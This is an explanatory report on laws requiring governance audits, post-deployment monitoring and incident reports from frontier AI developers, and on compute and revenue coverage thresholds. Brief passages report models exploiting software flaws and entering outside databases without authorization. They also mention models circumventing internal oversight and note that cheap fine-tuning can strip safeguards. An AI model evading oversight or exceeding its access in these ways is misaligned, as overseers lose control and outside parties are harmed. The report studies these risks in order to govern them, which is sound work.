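# Governance audits and post-deployment monitoring as legal duties on developers of advanced AI models

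## What the two duties are and how they entered law

A governance audit is an independent check of a company's organization, procedures and controls against stated criteria. Post-deployment monitoring means systematically collecting and analyzing information on how an AI model behaves after its release, how people use it and what harm it causes. Since 2024, several governments have written one or both of these duties into laws on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models near the limit of current capability, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These laws usually also require developers to report serious incidents. They reach few companies because they apply only above a threshold of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and the US state laws reserve their heavier duties for developers with large revenues.

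The European Union, California, New York and Illinois each have a law regulating developers of advanced AI models. All four laws require developers to report incidents. Only Illinois requires them to hire an independent auditor every year, and that duty starts in 2028.

### Audits, evaluations and verification

A company can do well on one kind of check and badly on another, so the law needs more specific terms than "audit", which writers on AI often use for any test by an outsider.

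A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, before a company releases a new model, a tester might ask it several hundred questions about handling dangerous viruses and compare its score with that of trained virologists. The result describes how the model performed under the conditions of that test.

*Auditing LLMs* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues) describes auditing as obtaining and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties and communicating the result to those with a stake in it. In a governance audit, the entity is the company. For example, the company may have a written rule that a named executive must review the safeguards before release whenever a model scores above a certain level on the virus questions. The auditor would read the minutes, compare dates and interview staff to find out whether the executive did the review, had the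 scores in time and had the power to refuse the release.

Verifying a claim is narrower. If a company announces that an outside laboratory tested its model for two weeks with the safeguards switched off, a verifier asks the laboratory and reads the access logs to determine whether the statement is true. Illinois's 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also provides for this kind of check, requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format so that others can verify claims about the model more easily.

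None of these can replace the others. An excellent evaluation does little good if nobody with authority over the release reads it, and perfect records don't make up for a worthless test.

### The three layers

Much of the vocabulary of governance audits comes from the preprint of *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), which sorts audits into three layers by what they examine. Governance audits examine the technology providers that design and distribute large language models. Model audits examine a model before release but after pre-training, the long first phase of training on bulk data. Application audits examine the products that other firms build on the model, such as a chatbot that a hospital uses to sort patients by urgency.

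Each layer of auditing is meant to inform the others. In the hospital example, if an application auditor finds that the chatbot plays down chest pain, a model auditor can turn that finding into a new test. A governance auditor can use it to ask whether the developer has a way for a hospital's complaint to reach the people who retrain the model.

One reason to audit the company as well as its models is that language models have two features that, according to Mökander and colleagues, make existing audit procedures inadequate. The models show emergent capabilities, meaning abilities that their developers did not plan for, and people can adapt them to a very wide range of tasks. No list of tests covers all of these abilities and uses. The organization is more stable, since a developer may replace its models several times a year while the same people, under the same rules, decide what to test,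 when to delay a release and how to respond to a warning. Some of what matters for safety, such as protecting a model's files from theft, is also not a property of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal for third-party assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices, likewise calls for a comprehensive, organization-level view.

Mökander and colleagues base the case for such audits on three ideas: that regular procedure and transparency contribute to good governance, that a proactive search for risks during design prevents harm, and that an auditor who is operationally independent of the company will judge it more objectively. These ideas are reasons to expect audits of AI developers to help, but they are not yet evidence that such audits do, and Mökander and colleagues also discuss the limits of auditing language models.

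### Why testing before release is not enough

Testing before release covers one version of a model, the tools and safeguards it has at the time, and the misuses testers have thought of. Most of these change after release.

After release, other companies buy access to a model and build products that the developer never tested, so a model tested as a general assistant may end up writing software for a power utility. It also has millions of users instead of a few dozen testers, and some of them spend months looking for a phrasing that defeats the safeguards and then publish it. Developers may later give a model that could only write text during testing a web browser or a command line, which can let it carry out a cyberattack that it could previously only describe. The safeguards also change when a developer retrains the model or loosens a filter that annoyed paying customers.

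The US state laws deal with part of this problem by treating some changes as a new release. In Illinois, a developer must publish a new transparency report before it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and a large developer must state in advance how it decides what counts as substantial. A new tool or a weaker filter may well not count, in which case only someone monitoring the model in use will notice the effect.

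*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, and that the harms that arise in practice matter more as more people adopt the models. It therefore recommends adverse event reporting, a system that collects reports of harm after release and passes them to regulators, who may already have the legal powers to act on what they learn.

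Starting at release is also too late for some risks, because developers use their own models, including unreleased ones, for research and programming. California's statute covers models that only a company's employees use, and it requires developers to address the risk of such a model circumventing internal oversight (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). That provision looks less speculative than it did in 2025, because models have now exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without authorization, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) records.

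### What a safety framework contains

In Illinois, an auditor's criteria come largely from the developer's own safety framework, its written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks, which Illinois and California call a frontier AI framework. The severe risk is "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

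The Illinois General Assembly lists ten topics that a large frontier developer must cover. California's list is the same in substance.

1. How the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.
2. The thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer assesses whether a model has reached them.
3. The mitigations it applies in the light of those assessments.
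4. How it reviews assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company.
5. Its use of third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations.
6. When it revises the framework, and which changes to a model call for a new public report.
7. How it secures unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against tampering and transfer.
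8. How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, the events that the law obliges it to report.
9. The internal governance practices that ensure all of this happens.
10. How it manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, including the circumvention of oversight.

Topics 2 to 4 form the core. For example, a developer might set a threshold at the point where a model gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. It would then test each new model against that threshold, add safeguards if the model crosses it, and have somebody decide whether the safeguards suffice. The developer must publish the framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if it describes what it has left out and why.

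The list sets no thresholds and prescribes no safeguards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) describes the approach as "very light-touch" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the law also requires a company to follow the methods it has laid down, which gives the framework its force. An auditor can therefore fault a developer for breaking its own rules or skipping one of the ten topics, but has much less basis for faulting a developer whose rules are weak. An auditor can also find more breaches of precise promises than of vague ones, which gives drafters an incentive to be vague.

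### From a comment letter to a statute

In 2023, GovAI, a British research organization, made an early proposal for both duties together. Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the three-layered scheme, worked there. GovAI was responding to a request from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, for views on how to hold AI developers to account. It recommended that the law require developers of foundation models to undergo third-party model and governance audits, both before and after deployment. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of the agency's report on the consultation, records the recommendation in a footnote, next to the objections.

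Business groups such as TechNet called mandatory audits premature because accepted standards did not exist. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and OpenAI argued that voluntary commitments should be enough for matters such as testing before deployment. The trade union federation AFL-CIO considered voluntary evaluations insufficient, and the Certification Working Group thought the costs were modest compared with the cost of developing the systems. NTIA supported requiring independent evaluations "where warranted" and judged the costs manageable. The burden on small firms is less of a concern under laws that apply their audit duty only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The objection about standards remains stronger, because the Illinois act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices"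 without naming any.

California's legislature made the first serious attempt to make audits a legal duty with SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required the largest developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Singer and Phillips-Robins recall that critics had attacked the bill's new liability for harms, its requirement to build in a shutdown capability, and its identity checks on cloud computing customers. They do not list the audit requirement among the critics' targets.

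The EU had meanwhile adopted its AI Act, which classifies the most capable general-purpose models as models with systemic risk. Since August 2, 2025, providers of these models have had to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks that arise from their development and use, and track and report serious incidents. The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties began a year later, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, contains more detailed commitments on monitoring after release and on outside evaluators. Neither text requires a yearly governance audit by an independent firm. European legislators were familiar with independent audits, since the EU's Digital Services Act requires them for very large online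 platforms, as the law firm Cooley points out.

After his veto, Newsom asked three research leaders for advice, and their working group published its report in June 2025 (Bommasani et al.). The group took no position on any bill. Its principles, under the motto "trust but verify", were that developers should publish more about their safety practices and that others should be able to check what they publish through whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and adverse event reports.

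Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put much of this into statute. Its drafts would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it first among the cuts made "to address opposition concerns", along with a reduction of the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. The act therefore leaves the "verify" half of the motto to incident reports, confidential summaries of internal-use risks and employees who speak up. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who favour the approach, still conclude a year later that California needs to strengthen its means of evaluation and assessment.

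New York followed a similar path. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed New York and Illinois among the states where lawmakers were considering annual third-party audits. The New York legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that same month. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 only after securing significant changes. Her signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), announced requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 text and replaces it with a new article that contains no audit duty. Hochul signed the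 bill on March 27, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the changes bring New York into line with California.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. When he signed it, he criticized Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported. Cooley calls Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. In most other respects, the act follows the California and New York template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) shows. All three states let developers comply through an equivalent federal standard, but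 Illinois will accept one only if it also requires third-party audits at least as strict as its own, a difference that may matter later. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI systems, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

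The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the Illinois General Assembly delayed the safety framework and audit requirements until January 1, 2028. The duty to report incidents has no separate date, so it begins when the act takes effect. Summaries of the act disagree on when it starts, and Cooley gives the 2028 date for the whole law.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Independent governance audit | Monitoring after release | Incident reports | Start date |
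|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | No | Providers must track serious incidents and mitigate risks from use | Yes, without undue delay | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | No; outside model evaluators, with exceptions | Yes | Yes, with set deadlines | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | No separate duty; framework must cover how the developer identifies incidents | Within 15 days; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | January 1, 2026 |
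| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted, not yet applicable | No | As in California | Within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet applicable | Yes, every year | As in California, from January 1, 2028 | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | Incident reports: January 1, 2027. Audit: January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |

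## Coverage by training compute

The EU and the three US states all measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a model with systemic risk. The US state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. Training compute is the first test for coverage, though revenue and official designation also affect who is covered.

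### Why lawmakers chose compute

A regulator who wants to act before a model is released needs a measure that is available before the model is trained. Compute meets this need because a developer has to reserve chips and money for a large training run well before it begins, while test scores are available only once there is a trained model to test. The AI Act relies on this advance planning in its recitals, which state that providers can know before they finish training a model whether it will pass the threshold.

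According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), compute also combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines give the example of a language model with only 600 million parameters that used 1.3 × 10^23 operations because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Another model has 3.8 billion parameters but used 7.5 × 10^22 operations, with 3.3 trillion tokens of training data. A rule based on parameters alone would have ranked the second model higher.

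The third reason is that capability has risen with training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers increase compute, data and parameters together. Costs have also risen with compute, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most start-ups, and the law doesn't need a separate exemption for them.

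### The formula and a worked case

For a language model of the usual kind, the compute of the main training run is approximately

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six has a simple origin. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

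Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Then

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The model's training compute is well above the EU's threshold and well below the US states' threshold. The model is similar in size to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama. *Neu: GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade-press article, attributes the same figure to Austria's regulator RTR.

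The formula uses active parameters because many recent models send each token through only part of the network. If the company's model had a trillion parameters in total but used only 200 billion for each token, putting the total into the formula would give 1.8 × 10^26, which is five times too high and would wrongly put the model above the US threshold. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

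A company can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. On Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak of 989 trillion operations per second, 3.6 × 10^25 operations take about 20 million chip-hours, or six weeks on 20,000 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $40 million, and a run at the US threshold would cost about $110 million.

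Suppose the company then continues training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards good answers. If this takes 1.8 times as much compute as the first run, it adds about 6.5 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to just over 10^26. The model then qualifies as a frontier model in Illinois, because the Illinois General Assembly included fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications in the count. A few years ago a ratio of 1.8 would have seemed implausibly high, since developers used most of their training compute on the first run. But when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training.

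A developer can cross the US compute threshold late, even after releasing an earlier version of the same model. To detect the crossing, it needs to estimate compute from hardware use, because the 6ND formula (six operations per parameter per training token) fits reinforcement learning badly. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer may discard many of those answers.

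### The EU's presumption and the duty to notify

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts, so the company in the example would have to notify it before that run began. The company would report the estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its actual compute use for as long as the model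 exists.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider may try to rebut the presumption by showing, with benchmark results or forecasts, that the model is not among the most advanced. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a response to systemic risk rather than a reason to deny that the risk exists. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end only if the Commission accepts it. If the facts later change substantially, the provider has to notify again.

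All this rests partly on guidelines that do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on its own interpretation.

### What counts towards the total

The Commission says providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it makes exceptions. Illinois's statute addresses which compute to count in one sentence, which leaves several of the cases covered by those exceptions open.

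| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| The original training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Counts | Not specified |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not specified |
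| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Does not count | Not specified |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Does not count | Not specified |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | Does not count | Not specified |
| Training a larger model whose abilities the developer transfers to this one | Does not count | Not specified |
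| Answering users after release | Does not count | Does not count |

Under the guidelines, a company that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have found the ten without the rest. The answers a model generates during reinforcement learning presumably count for the same reason, though the guidelines do not mention them.

The European Commission lets providers use any estimation method that they believe is accurate to within 30%. This margin makes no difference for the model in the example, but it matters closer to the threshold, where a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25. The Illinois definition contains no margin of error.

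### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Many companies build on other companies' models, and treating them all as providers would extend the law to thousands of firms that had only fine-tuned a chatbot.

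A modification of a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations exceeds the threshold if it uses more than 1.2 × 10^25, a third of the original compute. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission made the threshold relative to the original model's compute because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger.

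According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will stay below this level, and a modifier that exceeds it needs to document only its own changes. A modifier of a model with systemic risk must also assess and mitigate risk and notify the Commission.

The one-third rule is a reasonable guide to new capabilities, which usually take a lot of training, but a much worse guide to the loss of safeguards. Anyone who can download a model's weights can use a tiny fraction of the original compute to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Because the Commission's underlying test mentions systemic risk, the Commission could in principle treat a firm that did this as a provider, but the indicative one-third threshold would not alert it to the case.

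Illinois has no one-third rule. Its definition adds the compute of a developer's modifications to that of the "preceding foundation model" but does not specify who must have trained that earlier model. On a literal reading, a firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, has a frontier model of its own. But the act defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model using computing power above the threshold, which suggests that the firm would not qualify. The heavier duties fall only on companies with large revenues, so the ambiguity matters most for large software companies that adapt open-weight models.

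### How many models cross each line

By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of training runs, had identified more than 30 publicly announced models trained with over 10^25 operations (*Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*). The first was GPT-4, released in March 2023. Far fewer had passed 10^26. Epoch estimated that Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations.

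*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 FLOP (90% confidence intervals). It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months.

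These are counts of models, and the number of companies is smaller because one developer may release several large models a year. The counts are mostly outsiders' estimates, based on reported chip numbers, training times and costs. Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have largely not published their training compute, so nobody outside the companies and the authorities they notify can draw up a reliable list of covered models.

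A disclosure requirement in Illinois will help a little. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish the names of those that have filed. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but it need not give the training compute of any model, so a developer that wrongly believes it is below the compute threshold would be missing from the list.

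### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, that outsiders can verify it, for instance from a cloud provider's records, and that no other measure combines these properties. But they defend compute only as an initial filter. Exceeding the threshold would trigger notification and closer scrutiny, and later evaluations would help decide which safeguards the model needs.

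Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, replied to this reasoning in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She considers current thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail at reducing risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She points out that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token but are much less useful for predicting which abilities it will acquire. Small models also keep outperforming larger ones. Her examples include Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and outperformed the two-year-old BLOOM, which had 176 billion.

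The EU first designed the AI Act to regulate systems according to their use, whatever the technology inside them. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, raises the more legal objection that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart significantly from that neutrality.

Events since 2024 have supported Hooker on several points, starting with efficiency. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that pace continued, a developer in 2026 would need roughly 5 × 10^23 operations to match a model that took 10^25 in 2023. A fixed threshold would then still cover the leading developers, but it would miss more and more of those behind them.

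DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed that the gap could be much shorter than three years. It came out within weeks of the full release of OpenAI's o1 and performed about as well on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek built R1 on a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The reinforcement learning that followed used little compute by comparison. The total is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the US states'. Yet Bommasani and colleagues named R1 as an example of a frontier model in the report that shaped California's law.

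Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, creates another gap. Suppose a company uses a model with 200 billion active parameters to generate two trillion tokens of training text, which takes about 8 × 10^23 operations. A student model with 30 billion parameters then trains on ten trillion tokens, including those two trillion, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The total of 2.6 × 10^24 is far below the EU's threshold, although the student may have picked up much of what its teacher can do. The EU guidelines do not count the compute used to train the teacher. They may still cover a provider that distils its own model, because the Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. However, they don't explain how that principle applies to a separate student. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed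 distillation, efficiency and reinforcement learning as the developments that undermine compute thresholds.

Neither law counts the compute spent when people use a model. Since 2024, developers have sold models that work through a problem at length before they answer, and these models often perform better when they have more time. Two users of the same model can therefore get quite different capabilities from it, depending on how much they pay. Leaving this compute out is less serious than it may look, because models learn to use the extra time well largely through reinforcement learning, which both laws do count, and because a user who wants dangerous help on a large scale has to pay for the compute each time.

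GPT-5 is a harder case for treating training compute as a measure of danger. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than the older, less capable GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave better returns than another huge pre-training run. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model.

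If Epoch is right, ranking GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 by training compute puts them in the wrong order. Compute can still work as a filter, which only has to exempt models that plainly need no scrutiny. An EU official would want to examine both models, and both were very probably above the EU threshold of 10^25. The higher US threshold of 10^26 causes more of a problem, because many duties in the state laws apply to each frontier model. A developer that is already covered could release its most capable model without a transparency report if that model's training compute stayed below the threshold.

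Heim and Koessler's modest claim therefore holds up better than the laws that rely on it. Compute still separates a few dozen developers from everyone else, and it does so before training ends, but it no longer justifies assuming that a model below the threshold is harmless. A law that uses compute alone also gives developers a reason to move spending from activities that count toward the threshold to ones that don't, such as distillation from a model they already have. The EU can correct some of these errors by designating a model below the threshold, but the US state definitions include no such mechanism.

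### Who can move the lines

In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Commission may also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could supplement the count of operations with a test of capability.

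Bertuzzi reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany want a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have also supported a revision. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published an outside study, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), by Erben, Negele, Heim and others. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25.

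In the US states, the compute threshold is part of the statute, so only the legislature can change it. California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend updates. In Illinois, the emergency management agency may recommend changes in a yearly report that starts in January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins. Bommasani and colleagues had advised California to make sure it could replace the measure as well as the threshold when circumstances change.

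Whether the compute thresholds should rise or fall is unclear. The EU defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the best models, and the European Commission expects the level to rise as those models improve, which argues for a higher threshold. The US state laws address catastrophic risks that don't depend on how a model compares with others. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when better models exist, and efficiency gains let developers build such a model with less compute every year. That argues for a lower threshold, although it would also cover many more models that pose no such risk.

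A threshold could also rise automatically as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a far steadier number than under either fixed threshold. The rule would suit the EU's relative definition. But to know whether the law applied to it, a developer would need to know the size of its largest competitor's training run, which competitors rarely publish. The regulator would have to collect these figures in confidence and announce a new threshold at regular intervals.

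## Coverage by revenue, capability or official designation

A compute threshold does not account for who built a model, what the model can do or how many people use it. Lawmakers have added tests for these factors but disagree about which to use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the rules for frontier AI differ much more in what they govern than in how they govern it.

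### The $500 million line

The US state laws apply a few duties to every frontier developer and the rest only to large ones. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a smaller developer must still publish a short report with each new model, with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, protect employees who disclose serious dangers and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a safety framework, a yearly audit or quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The main civil penalties in Illinois and New York apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but doesn't face those penalties.

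California was the first to set a revenue threshold. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening small start-ups. The committee's later analysis lists the increase to $500 million among the concessions to opponents.

The usual argument for such a line is that compliance has fixed costs. A $500,000 audit takes 0.1% of revenue from a company at the line, but 5% from one that earns $10 million. However, the compute test already excludes nearly all small companies, since a training run at the US threshold costs about $110 million at the rental price assumed earlier. For now, the revenue test mainly exempts developers with plenty of money and few sales. The AI laboratory Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. If such a laboratory trained a model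 using more than 10^26 operations, Illinois would not require it to hire an auditor. The revenue line will exempt more small firms as compute gets cheaper and more of them can afford a run of that size.

The test also uses the previous year's revenue. Suppose a start-up releases its first model in January 2028 and earns $3 billion that year. It becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029. Illinois allows 90 days after a developer first qualifies, so the audit duty begins in April 2029, 15 months after the model went on sale.

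Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. The text of California's act, as given in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), uses the same definition. A company therefore can't avoid coverage by training models in one subsidiary and collecting the revenue in another. If a retailer with $40 billion in sales buys a controlling stake in a small laboratory, the retailer's sales count too, because the law does not limit the total to revenue from AI. The revenue of a minority investor without control does not count. Illinois does not define "control", which leaves room for dispute over a joint venture that two companies own equally.

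A state-backed laboratory could fall outside the Illinois and New York laws in two ways. Both laws define a developer as a "person", a term that covers companies and other nongovernmental organizations, so neither covers a government department that trains its own model. A separate company funded by a government is a person, but the government's budget does not count as an affiliate's revenue, so the company could fall below the revenue threshold. The revenue of other commercial companies under the same state owner might count, since the definition of an affiliate includes persons under common control.

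Accounts of New York's law disagree about these tests because the text changed after the governor signed it, and some still describe the earlier version. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the version signed in December 2025 defined covered developers by the cost of compute and that lawmakers had agreed to use the revenue threshold instead. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* follows the earlier version, giving a compute cost above $100 million as part of the definition of a frontier model. The amended text from the New York State Senate contains no cost figure. It sets the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people, as Illinois does, whereas the repealed text set it at 100 or more.

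The amendment also dropped a second part of the old definition, which covered some models that developers made by distilling a frontier model. That part addressed one of the main gaps in compute thresholds, and neither New York nor Illinois now has an equivalent.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a company's characteristics should generally decide whether the law applies to it. The paper's sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

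Research spending and revenue select different companies. A start-up that spends $1.2 billion of its investors' money on research would be covered only by Ball and Ramakrishnan's test. A software company with $2 billion in revenue that spends $150 million on one large training run would be covered only by the states' test. Counting planned spending also removes most of the delay of relying on last year's accounts.

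Part of the argument concerns administration. Legislators who set a compute threshold have to decide whether a run that fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint counts twice, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. They may also have to decide whether to cover a small model whose design came from research that a larger, covered model carried out. States could decide differently, leaving the same model covered in one state and exempt in another. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of leading companies, and their spending, to change much more slowly than the models. Legislators without technical training can also follow changes in companies and spending more easily.

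The other part concerns risks that don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training algorithm, or a company might quietly abolish the committee that reviews its releases. In another example, a developer has a very capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. The danger arises when somebody connects the two, and the weaker model may be far below any threshold.

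Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulation can concentrate on the product because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory usually doesn't make that drug riskier. AI models are closer to financial products, since developers keep changing them and the systems around them after release.

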